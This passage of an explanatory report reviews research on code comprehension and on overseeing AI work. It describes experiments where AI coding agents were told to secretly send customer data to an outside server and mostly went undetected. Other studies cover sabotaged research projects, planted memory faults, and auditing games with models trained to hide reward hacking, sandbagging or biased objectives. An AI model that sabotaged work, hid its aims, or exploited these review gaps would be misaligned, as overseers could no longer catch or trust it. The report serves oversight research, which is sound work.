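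Pennington distinguishes four kinds of information in a program: its goals, its control flow (the order in which steps run), its data flow (what happens to each value) and the conditions that trigger each action. A description that makes one of these clear tends to obscure the others. The refund function has almost no control flow, so a reader understands that part at once. The fault is in its data flow, where it treats an amount in dinars as a plain number.

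Reading from a guess can miss the fault as follows:

1. The reader knows the shop's rule, sees the name `approve`, and guesses that the function applies the $100 limit.
2. The reader looks for a comparison between the amount and 100.
3. The comparison is there, and it points the right way.
4. Nothing on the page contradicts the guess, so the reader stops.

If the line had been `request.amount > 100`, step 3 would have failed and the reader would have looked more closely. A missing check has no line of its own, so the reader has no faulty line to notice. Working out the program's meaning from its individual symbols wouldn't necessarily help either, because the reader would correctly conclude that the program compares a number with 100.

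This sequence is deduced from Brooks's model rather than observed in an experiment. But it fits the capture-the-flag experiment, in which people apparently stopped once they had found a winning plan.

Sometimes the fault isn't visible in the function. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that a programmer's understanding can go wrong when it rests on only local clues. A delocalized plan is one whose parts are scattered through a program. Suppose the shop's website converts every amount to dollars before it calls `approve`. The function is then correct, but becomes wrong if someone adds a second refund page without the conversion. A reviewer who reads only the function can't tell these situations apart.

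### Small constructs that people misread

Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that people regularly misread, which they call atoms of confusion. They count a person as confused if the person thinks a program's output is different from what it actually is.

Researchers took 19 code constructs that they suspected of confusing readers from winning entries in a contest for unreadable C programs. They then asked 73 people to predict the output of short programs, averaging about four lines. Each program came in two versions that did the same thing, one with the suspect construct and one without it. Fifteen of the 19 constructs caused significantly more mistakes.

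The largest effect came from numbers written like this:

```c
int V1 = 013;
printf("%d\n", V1);
```

It looks as if the program will print 13, but it prints 11:

1. In C, a zero at the start of a whole number means that the number is in base 8.
2. In base 8, the 1 stands for one eight and the 3 for three ones, so 013 is 8 + 3 = 11.
3. The second line prints the value in ordinary decimal notation, as 11.

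Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues found that people answered correctly about 60 percentage points more often when the program contained 11 instead of 013, so at least 60% of the answers about the 013 version must have been wrong. The smallest significant effect, 10 points, came from leaving out an explicit comparison with zero.

If a C programmer wrote the refund limit as `0100`, perhaps to line it up with four-digit numbers, the limit would be $64. The current version of Python rejects such a number, so this mistake can't get into the shop's function.

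Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, ran a similar experiment with 132 students, mostly in their first year. Across 14 constructs, 37% of answers were wrong when the construct was present and 13% when it was not. Students also looked at pairs of programs side by side and said which version was more confusing. Four of the constructs show how little these opinions had to do with the mistakes:

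| Construct | Wrong answers with it | Wrong answers without it | Called it the more confusing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in an unusual notation, such as 013 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 22 | 5 of 18 |
| Conversion between types of number | 13 of 23 | 1 of 19 | 8 of 28 |
| Missing braces around a block of code | 13 of 32 | 4 of 31 | 28 of 30 |
| Bad indentation, with braces present | 2 of 33 | 0 of 24 | 24 of 33 |

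Most students objected to bad indentation but almost never misread it. Few objected to octal numbers like 013, though most misread them, and some answered one of these questions quite fast. A reviewer who reads 013 as 13 isn't puzzled by the line, so they have no reason to ask a colleague about it.

The table also shows that code rewritten to be clearer can still be unclear to the people who read it. In the Java experiment, the replacement for 013 was an explicit command to read "13" in base 8, and almost half the answers were still wrong.

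### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The Java results probably overstate how often professionals would make these mistakes. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, had 14 programmers think aloud while reading eight short C programs each. The group was small, but the five students made 14 mistakes in 40 answers, while the nine professionals made 3 in 72.

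The recordings also show that 7 of the 17 wrong answers were at least partly due to something other than the construct under test, which a simple count of mistakes can hide. Some people had never seen the notation, and others misremembered its meaning. One student guessed that C ignores the zero in 013 because they believed that Python does.

Three answers were right even though the person had misunderstood something. One professional thought that C gives "and" (`&&`) and "or" (`||`) equal priority and works from left to right, but C groups "and" first. Both rules give "true" for `0 && 1 || 2`, so the answer was correct. For `2 || 1 && 0`, the professional's rule would give "false", but C gives "true".

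Error rates in these experiments may therefore underestimate misunderstanding. A company that tests its reviewers with a few example inputs has the same problem, since a reviewer can predict every output correctly with the wrong rule in mind.

*Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 large C and C++ projects and found a confusing construct about every 23 lines. These constructs were strongly correlated with bug fixes, and projects with more of them also had more security vulnerabilities. These correlations don't show that the constructs caused the problems, because difficult software may have more of both.

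### Names and deliberate obfuscation

Names are some of the most important beacons, and names made of full English words help most. The textbook page *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension*, citing research from 2006, explains that when a function has no comments, people depend almost entirely on names to understand what it is about.

But a computer doesn't check whether a name is accurate. Suppose the shop's function was called `convert_and_approve`, and a programmer removed the currency conversion but kept the name. A reader would have good reason to think the function handles dinars. In Brooks's model, a wrong name is worse here than a meaningless one, because it both prompts a wrong guess and seems to confirm it.

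The experiments on confusing constructs can't show how large this effect is, because their programs used names like V1 and V2. Langhout and Aniche acknowledge that such names make code harder to understand. Meaningful names might have helped people understand some of the constructs, or made them more confident in a wrong reading.

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. To test its effect, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues asked 43 people to work out the output of four programs based on winners of the unreadable-code contest. Beforehand, the researchers gave all the programs neutral names and a tidy layout, then made a second version of each without the confusing constructs. No one saw both versions of the same program.

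With the clearer versions, people were five times as likely to get the entire output right, and they gave up a quarter as often and got lost half as often. Both versions had the same layout and the same kind of names, so the small constructs alone made a large difference. Removing them still left some confusion. For example, many participants didn't know that C sets some variables to zero automatically.

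Contest programs contain far more of these constructs than ordinary code does, so readers can easily tell that the programs are difficult. For oversight, giving up is a fairly safe failure, because a reviewer who can't follow a program knows it and can refuse to approve it. Misreading ordinary-looking code is more dangerous, because the reviewer may approve it without hesitation.

### Brain activity and eye movements

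Reviewers may react to confusing code even when they don't report a problem. In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), Bergum, Maurer and colleagues showed 24 people 72 short Java programs each, half of which contained a confusing construct. An eye tracker recorded where people looked, and scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity (EEG).

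| Measure | Clear programs | Confusing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88% | 70% |
| Average reading time | 11.2 seconds | 12.2 seconds |
| Rated easy to understand | 86% | 82% |

Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but people took only one second longer, and the share of programs they rated easy fell by 4 points. Asking reviewers whether a script was easy would have revealed little of the drop in accuracy.

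The brain recordings did differ between the confusing and clear versions. Between about 390 and 660 milliseconds after people first looked at a confusing construct, the signal at the front of the head was more positive. Researchers have seen a similar response to unexpected but plausible words, as when people read that a man bought a woman a pearl necklace for her "collection" and they expected "birthday".

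This suggests that people react to unusual code within about half a second, but it doesn't show that they know they are confused or that they interpret the code correctly. Bergum and colleagues suspect that the response appears only when people work out what the code means, but they leave testing this to later experiments. The result is also an average over many people and programs, so it can't identify the line that one reviewer has misread.

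Some of the code that confuses human readers also seems to be hard for language models to predict. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared these brain recordings with a model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is. A token's perplexity is the inverse of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100. Code with higher perplexity tended to produce a stronger brain response.

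Software could use this to highlight lines that are likely to confuse reviewers, which would be much cheaper than an electrode experiment. But the method finds unusual code, whether or not it is faulty. The line `return request.amount < 100` is so ordinary that it would probably get a low score even if it were wrong.

Eye tracking has also produced some advice about how to read code, though the evidence is weaker. In *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026) studied a small group of students answering questions about 16 Java programs within a time limit. Many of the programs contained loops with a starting value, a condition for continuing, and an update step that changes the value each time. When students answered correctly, they were more likely to have looked back and forth between the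 update step and the other parts.

Of the 119 successful attempts, 84 were on easy programs, while 69 of the 81 unsuccessful ones were on hard programs. The difference in eye movements may therefore come partly from the difficulty of the programs and not from how well people read them, which weakens the case for training reviewers to copy the eye movements of successful readers.

In *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, Su and McMillan (2026) trained a model to predict how long programmers will look at each word. Its predictions matched real eye movements better than an earlier method's did. A tool like this might show which parts of a script reviewers are likely to skip, but it can't show whether they understood the parts they looked at. It might therefore not help with the refund function, because anyone who reviews it will look at its only working line.

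### Why readability scores are a poor test

Lehmen and colleagues review the research on measures of code complexity and conclude that these measures are, at best, weakly related to human behavior. A company would be relying on such a measure if it required every procedure to be "readable" and enforced the rule with software that calculated a score from features such as line length or the number of branches.

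Part of the problem is that the score depends only on the code, not on who is reading it or what they need to find out. The students in the think-aloud experiment made far more mistakes than the professionals, but a program's score is the same for both groups. Small details can also matter more than anything the score counts. For example, 013 and 11 differ in length by one character and have the same number of branches, but their rates of correct answers differed by 60 percentage points.

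Asking people to rate readability doesn't solve this, as the students' opinions about 013 and indentation show. Expert advice isn't dependable either. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues found that style guides for Linux and NASA recommend leaving out braces in some places, although doing so caused more mistakes in the researchers' experiment. A review of formatting by Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2022) found that indenting blocks properly helped people, but the evidence on how to join words in names was contradictory. One experiment favored names like `refundLimit`, and another favored `refund_limit`.

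Predicting people's actual answers may be more useful. Lehmen and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, on nine earlier studies of how people read code. Its predictions were closer to the participants' answers than those of Llama 3.1, the model it is based on. If such predictions become accurate enough, a company could use them to find programs that its reviewers are likely to misunderstand.

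The refund function would still pass any sensible readability rule, because it is short, its names are ordinary English words, and it contains no confusing construct. That is a good reason to test reviewers with specific questions, such as what happens to a request for 90 dinars.

### Which findings apply to prose

Pennington treats a program as a kind of text and considers written instructions its closest relative. Like a program, a recipe for spaghetti carbonara has a goal, ordered steps, ingredients that change along the way, and conditions such as when to heat the bowl. A cook can know the order of the steps without being able to say where all the cheese goes. Similarly, someone who reads a SKILL.md file might learn its steps but not notice what the agent does with a customer's data.

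People probably also work from a guess when they read prose. In the theory of text comprehension that Pennington uses, readers fill in what a text leaves out with what they already know. The student teams who built the Tamagotchi did this when they resolved ambiguities without realizing it. The brain recordings also support this, because the response to confusing code resembles the response to an unexpected word in a sentence. The eye-tracking results are less likely to apply to prose, because people jump around much more when reading code than ordinary text.

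The experiments on confusing constructs depend on code having a fixed meaning. The rules of C make 013 equal to 11, so a researcher can mark an answer of 13 as wrong. No such rules fix the meaning of an instruction such as "within 30 days", so a researcher could only compare people's predictions with what a particular model does.

Fixing a confusing passage is also riskier in prose than in code. A programmer can replace 013 with 11 and know that the program will do the same thing. If an author rewrites an instruction to make it clearer to people, the model interpreting it may behave differently, so somebody has to test the skill again.

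Programmers who aren't sure what a line of code does can also run it. One student in the Java experiment said they "would probably have to just run the code to find out". A single run is enough to establish what 013 means, which isn't true of a prose instruction. But people run a line to check it only if they doubt their own reading, and few of the students found 013 confusing.

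## Experiments on reviewing the work of AI agents

In most of the code experiments so far, people only had to read a short program. People who work with an AI agent usually review its output while doing other work. The agent may write code for hours and can answer questions about it, and the reviewer wants the task finished.

### Developers whose agent had a hidden aim

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), more than 100 developers each spent about five hours on a coding task with an AI agent that the researchers had given a harmful side task. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or MiniMax M2.7. Of the developers, 94% failed to detect the sabotage.

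A newsletter summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, gives the counts behind this figure. The 107 developers were building an online shop, and the side task was to add code that would send customers' personal data (invented by the researchers) to an outside server. Of the 88 sessions without a monitor, 83 ended with the harmful code in the project, which is 94% and matches the paper. Given 5 failures in 88 sessions, the true failure rate of the sabotage in similar sessions could be as high as about 13%, but is unlikely to be higher.

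According to the summary, 86% of the participants reported a background related to security and 70% had more than three years of coding experience. The main problem seems to have been that they checked whether the automated tests passed instead of reading the code. One said, "I'm always used to clicking approve directly." A few asked the agent about something odd, got a plausible answer and approved the change. Asking the author is a normal part of code review, but it doesn't work as a check when the author is hiding something.

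On a five-point scale, the developers' average trust in coding agents rose from 3.52 before the session to 3.71 after it, then fell to 2.98 when the researchers told them about the sabotage. The 11 people who caught it had started with somewhat lower trust than those who missed it (3.18 versus 3.56). Because only 11 people caught the sabotage, this is weak evidence for choosing reviewers by how much they distrust AI.

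The researchers explicitly instructed the agents to commit sabotage, and two of the four models refused at first. The experiment covered only one application and one kind of harm. Because every agent had the hidden aim, there were no honest sessions in which a developer could have raised a false alarm.

### Warnings that developers ignored

In 19 further sessions, a cheaper language model monitored the agent and showed security warnings to the developer. It flagged the sabotage in 16 sessions (84%). The harmful code still got into the project in 63% of the sessions, compared with 94% without the monitor.

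Most of the loss came after the monitor had given a correct and clearly visible warning. In the 16 sessions with such a warning, 9 developers (56%) accepted the code anyway. With so few sessions, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership attributes 6 of the 9 acceptances to minimal code review.

A short instruction had made a large difference to people reviewing human-written code, but reviewing was their whole task. Here the warning interrupted people who were trying to finish something else. In everyday use, a monitor would also flag honest agents by mistake, and developers who had dismissed many false alarms would probably ignore even more of the real warnings.

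Most participants (70%) preferred a monitor that suggests a repair and leaves the decision to them, while 19% preferred one that deletes the flagged code and reports it afterwards, and 9% wanted only a warning. Suggesting a repair still depends on somebody reading the proposal before accepting it. Automatic deletion removes that dependence, but every false alarm would delete sound code.

### Attention to AI-written code

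People might read code more carefully if they knew that an AI had written it. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, humans wrote all the code, including the pieces labelled as AI-generated, so any difference in reading had to come from the label.

Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, which came to about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line piece. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length with or without the label. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time without being more thorough. Many participants, however, had said in interviews that they read the labelled code more thoroughly.

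The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. This check would miss the fault in the refund function if the prompt was "approve refunds under $100", because the code does exactly that.

Reviewers in real projects also seem to spend more effort on AI-generated code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. The comparison wasn't randomized, though, so the AI-generated changes may have needed more discussion anyway.

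### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Writing a program forces a person to think about how it works, and an agent removes the need to write it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 54 computer science students who built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general code snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterward, all the students answered questions about their own programs.

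Students who used the agent built more accurate programs in less time than those who used the chatbot, but understood them less. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with the same spread, a typical student with the agent would have scored below about 79% of those with the chatbot.

Among the students with the agent, those who reviewed more actively understood more:

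| How they handled the agent's edits | Students | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% |

Students could use more than one method. Those who went file by file already knew more about web programming, which may explain part of their lead. Even so, their average was lower than the chatbot group's.

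The result may not fully apply to oversight. Students saw only short snippets of their program while answering, so the test partly measured memory, whereas a reviewer normally has the code on screen. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in questions about what the website would do if a piece of code changed, which are the closest to a reviewer's job.

Students who used the agent knew that they understood less, and their ratings of their own understanding broadly matched their scores. They still preferred the agent, accepting weaker understanding in return for speed. Confusing constructs pose a different problem, because programmers misread them without noticing.

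### Audits of whole research projects

Two experiments on AI research are better evidence of how well a careful reader would do than results from developers who barely read the code, because the auditors knew that sabotage was possible and had up to two hours to look for it.

Both experiments use a measure called AUROC, for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each auditor gives a project a suspicion score, such as a 70% chance of sabotage. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

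AUROC = P(sabotaged score > honest score) + ½ P(scores equal)

Suppose an auditor scores two sabotaged projects at 60% and 40%, and two honest ones at 50% and 20%. The sabotaged project has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure is convenient for comparing auditors because it needs no cutoff for raising an alarm, but a company can't use it to predict how many false alarms it will get.

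Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark from April 2026, contains nine machine-learning codebases. Each has an honest version that reproduces a research finding and one or two sabotaged versions that reverse it. Auditors received a paper and a codebase, gave a suspicion score, and ranked up to five proposed fixes. The top-1 fix rate is the share of sabotaged codebases for which the highest-ranked fix was right.

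| Auditor | AUROC | Top-1 fix rate | Right fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People assisted by language models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The human reviewers had 15 minutes to read the paper and 1 hour 45 minutes to review the code. They also had an audit that GPT-5.2 had already written. Some said they relied heavily on models even to understand the codebase, so the table compares a model with people who were using models.

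Auditors found errors in code or mathematics more often than poor decisions about experimental design. Gemini 3.1 Pro's list of fixes nearly always included the right one for a logic error. According to the benchmark's paper, a missing important step is probably the hardest problem to find, which fits the results for omissions in requirements documents.

Honest research code also contains odd choices, which made most auditors too suspicious. They gave most projects scores above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was not suspicious enough, and often gave a score below 50% even when it had proposed the correct fix.

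### A harder test with full records

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, a human expert played the role of a future AI saboteur. The expert carried out ten new research projects honestly and produced twelve sabotaged versions, each meant to change the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of active work. They had the report, the code, a log of commands and file changes, and two AI-written audits. They could also rerun the code or run new experiments, with no limit on computing costs.

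Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. That range includes both 0.5, which is chance, and the 0.68 that people achieved on the earlier benchmark, so the result doesn't establish that auditing whole projects is harder.

With a 50% cutoff for raising an alarm, the auditors' detection rate was 55% and their false alarm rate was 35%. A 30% cutoff would have raised the detection rate to 82% but also the false alarm rate to 73%. The auditors had been told to assume even odds, and always answering 50% would have given a slightly smaller average squared error than their actual estimates did.

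Suspecting a project is also easier than explaining what is wrong with it. The sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws. Counting each flaw once for every person who audited its project, auditors had 155 chances to find a flaw and fully identified it in 27 cases (17%). Sixteen of the flaws were not even partly identified by any human auditor. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly did, but none found either of the other two serious flaws. Finding a real problem may be a good reason to reject a project, but fixing that problem won't make the rest trustworthy.

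Adding auditors helped more than giving one auditor more time. Three 30-minute audits by different people, when combined, scored an average of 39% for finding serious flaws, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute audit. A partial identification earned half credit. The 39% figure assumes that somebody could pick the right diagnoses out of the wrong ones, which would be difficult because auditors often gave the correct explanation little weight.

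The saboteur knew the honest result before starting, an advantage that a real one might not have. But the rules required sabotage in every assigned version, while a real saboteur could wait for a good opportunity. No person or model identified any of the planted flaws in the two attacks that the researcher expected to be hardest to diagnose. Auditors were no less suspicious of those projects, though two attacks are too few to generalize from.

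### Automated reviews as a starting point

The people in both auditing experiments had AI-written audits to help them. Companies often add an automated review, hoping that a person will build on it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly kept to the lines it had flagged. They reported more minor issues than developers who started without a review, but did not report a larger number of serious ones.

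The draft reviews didn't save time either. Even with a review that correctly listed every planted issue, people took about as long as they did without help, because they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. The experiment used a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. A current model would write better drafts, but that could also make it harder to persuade reviewers to look beyond them.

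In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking an agent's work often concentrated on parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A new interface raised their confidence in their answers by about half a standard deviation, but this confidence is of little use if it comes from having checked the easy parts.

### What AI reviewers catch on their own

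A company could also have an AI review the work without a person. On the sabotaged research projects, the strongest models did at least as well as the human auditors on average, even though the models couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the planted flaws and GPT-6 Astra 26%, compared with 17% for people. The two models' AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.74. Given the uncertainty, the true differences could be zero. People and models found partly different flaws, but 13 of the 33 were not fully identified by any person or model.

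AI reviewers have much higher catch rates on a narrower task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, had AI agents plant exploitable memory faults in 14 widely used open-source libraries. The reviewers' instructions said that most changes were safe and asked them to repair any such fault. After each review, software reran the attack, and the reviewer got credit only if the attack no longer worked. This table covers 1,088 valid attacks:

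| Reviewer | Attacks caught | Missed attacks that it approved | Missed attacks where it repaired the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 81% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% | 21% | 79% |

GPT-6-Sol rejected most of the changes that it failed to repair, so a company that discarded every rejected change would have stopped those attacks. The company would also have discarded any honest change that the reviewer wrongly rejected, and the experiment didn't measure how many there would be. Without a false alarm rate, a company can't judge from the 91% catch rate how far to trust a rejection.

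The review records suggest why some attacks got through. When Sonnet 5 had to check between 50 and 199 changes at once, it never opened or displayed any of the planted lines in 38% of the attacks it missed. On a set of 143 attacks, it caught 90% when it saw only the relevant changes and 80% when it saw the whole history. So AI reviewers also miss more attacks when there is a lot of other code to read.

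Sonnet 5 sometimes read the right line and still missed the problem. It wrote no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, and passing tests may have reassured the reviewer, as they did the developers working with the sabotaging agents. These correlations may not be causal, since a reviewer that already suspects a line is more likely to write a test for it.

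GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Of the 1,088 attacks, 28 got past all three reviewers, whereas only one or two would have if the reviewers' misses had been independent. Some faults were evidently hard for every model to detect, as some requirements faults were for every human reader.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best reviewing model found 71.9% of real, unintended bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. That 71.9% is lower than the rate for sabotage, but it doesn't show that unintended bugs are harder to catch, because they were of many kinds and the reviewers weren't told to look for a particular one.

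Performance was up to 25.5% lower on one company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there could be recognized only with knowledge of the wider project. The refund function has this kind of bug, because a reviewer has to know that the shop accepts dinars to recognize it. Giving the model that knowledge would probably help more than asking it to reread the line.

### AI review of prose instructions

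These catch rates are all for code or research based on code. The best comparison for prose is *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, in which Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to instruction files for coding agents, including SKILL.md files. They collected 1,962 concerns from past reviews, checked that each was sound, and had three AI review tools examine the same changes with access to the full project. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns.

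Instruction files can contain factual errors. One told an agent to build software with a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist yet. In past reviews, missing content and factual errors made up about 25% of human reviewers' concerns but only 5% of AI reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers commented far more on surface structure. On this evidence, an AI reviewer might correct the formatting of the refund instruction without adding the missing currency rule.

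The code experiment and the prose study scored reviewers differently, so their results don't show that AI reviewers are 20 or more times better at code than at prose. The code experiment tested whether a planted fault still worked after the review. In the prose study, a tool got credit only for raising the same point as an earlier reviewer, so a tool that found a different, equally serious problem would get no credit. Many of the points were also matters of judgment, such as whether an instruction was needed at all.

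The tools also ran on older models than the strongest ones in the code experiments. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by planting the same fault in a skill's prose and in its script, then measuring detection and false alarms for both. For the prose version, they would also have to run the repaired skill repeatedly.

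## Interpretability experiments on learned policies

In every experiment described so far, reviewers could read what they were inspecting. A learned policy is a file of numbers, so reviewers have to examine it in other ways.

The simplest experiment is to choose inputs and watch the outputs, which doesn't require access to the weights. Reviewers may also be able to read the training data. Someone who looked through the staff decisions used to train the shop's refund network might notice that every refund was in dollars, which is a good reason to test other currencies. But the data doesn't show what the network learned from it, and a company that buys a finished model may never see the data.

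Reviewers with access to a network's weights can record its activations, the values its units compute while processing an input. A large language model computes thousands of activations for every token at every layer, and most mean little on their own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The usual procedure has five steps:

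1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, this gives a list of 8,192 numbers, x, for each token.
2. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list with one entry per feature, f = max(0, Wx + b). The entries show how active each feature is, and negative values become zero.
3. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, x̂ = Df + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length 1.
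4. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of features, so that only a few are active for any token, and λ sets the balance between the two.
5. A person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and writes a label for it, such as "currency".

Suppose a layer had two units, and the autoencoder had three features with the directions (1, 0) for currency, (0, 1) for amounts and (0.6, 0.8) for complaints. It could reconstruct the activations (3, 4) exactly by activating currency at 3 and amounts at 4, or by activating only complaints at 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the second. If the customer was asking about a currency and an amount, the complaints label would mislead the reviewer even though the reconstruction was perfect.

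The output is also long. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active features at every token. An investigator couldn't have used the raw list, so they had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme.

A feature list also helps less when the fault is an omission. If the refund network never learned anything about currency, no feature will represent the missing rule. A reviewer could look for a currency feature while the network handles a request in dinars, but by then the decision would have revealed the fault.

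### An auditing game with four teams

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behavior and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with four teams of human auditors. The model had a reward-hacking objective: it pursued high scores from its training process in ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers had also trained it to conceal this objective.

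Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. This is one of the few results on learned policies that come from human auditors, and it shows that people can sometimes uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

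Another game in 2025, run by Taylor and colleagues, involved models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify these models.

People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. To compare many tools on many models, researchers have replaced the human auditors with AI agents.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

AuditBench has four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

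Two of the four versions learned the behavior from example conversations, and the other two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each of the 56 models, every figure in this table comes from 896 runs:

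| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer. All three can elicit information that a model has learned not to reveal when it answers as an assistant.

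These three methods helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, its success rate was 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than with chat alone. It often didn't use the method it was given, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it tended to supply words that the target would probably have said anyway.

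Access to the model's internals helped less. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or changed activations, including sparse autoencoders. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

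A sparse autoencoder did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one such model, the investigator found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. However, text completion and prefilling with varied prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

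A correct clue didn't always lead the investigator to the right guess. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models toward honesty hindered the investigation because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

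The training method affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model (documents, weaker training) and 22.2% on the hardest (examples, stronger training). Text completion had success rates above 80% on models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned text about their own behavior and could reproduce it. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers had tuned their tools only on models with the weaker training, which may partly explain why the tools did better on those models.

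Nobody knows which type most resembles a model that has gone wrong by accident or through real sabotage, so a company that tested its auditors only on the easiest type could become far too confident in them.

None of these figures includes a false alarm rate, because every model in the benchmark had a hidden behavior. The investigator also had ten guesses and succeeded if any one of them was right. For a model with no hidden behavior, all ten guesses would be wrong, and a company would have to rule out each one.

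### Predicting what happens after a change of input

Reviewers also want to know what caused a model's behavior, so they can predict when it will happen again. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with this, using odd behaviors that arose spontaneously in ordinary conversations.

In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave 2 to 9. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. The original names had caused most of the mistakes, and wrong names can mislead human readers too.

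For each such case in the test, a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would affect the behavior. The researchers had already run the changed prompt, so they knew its effect. They counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

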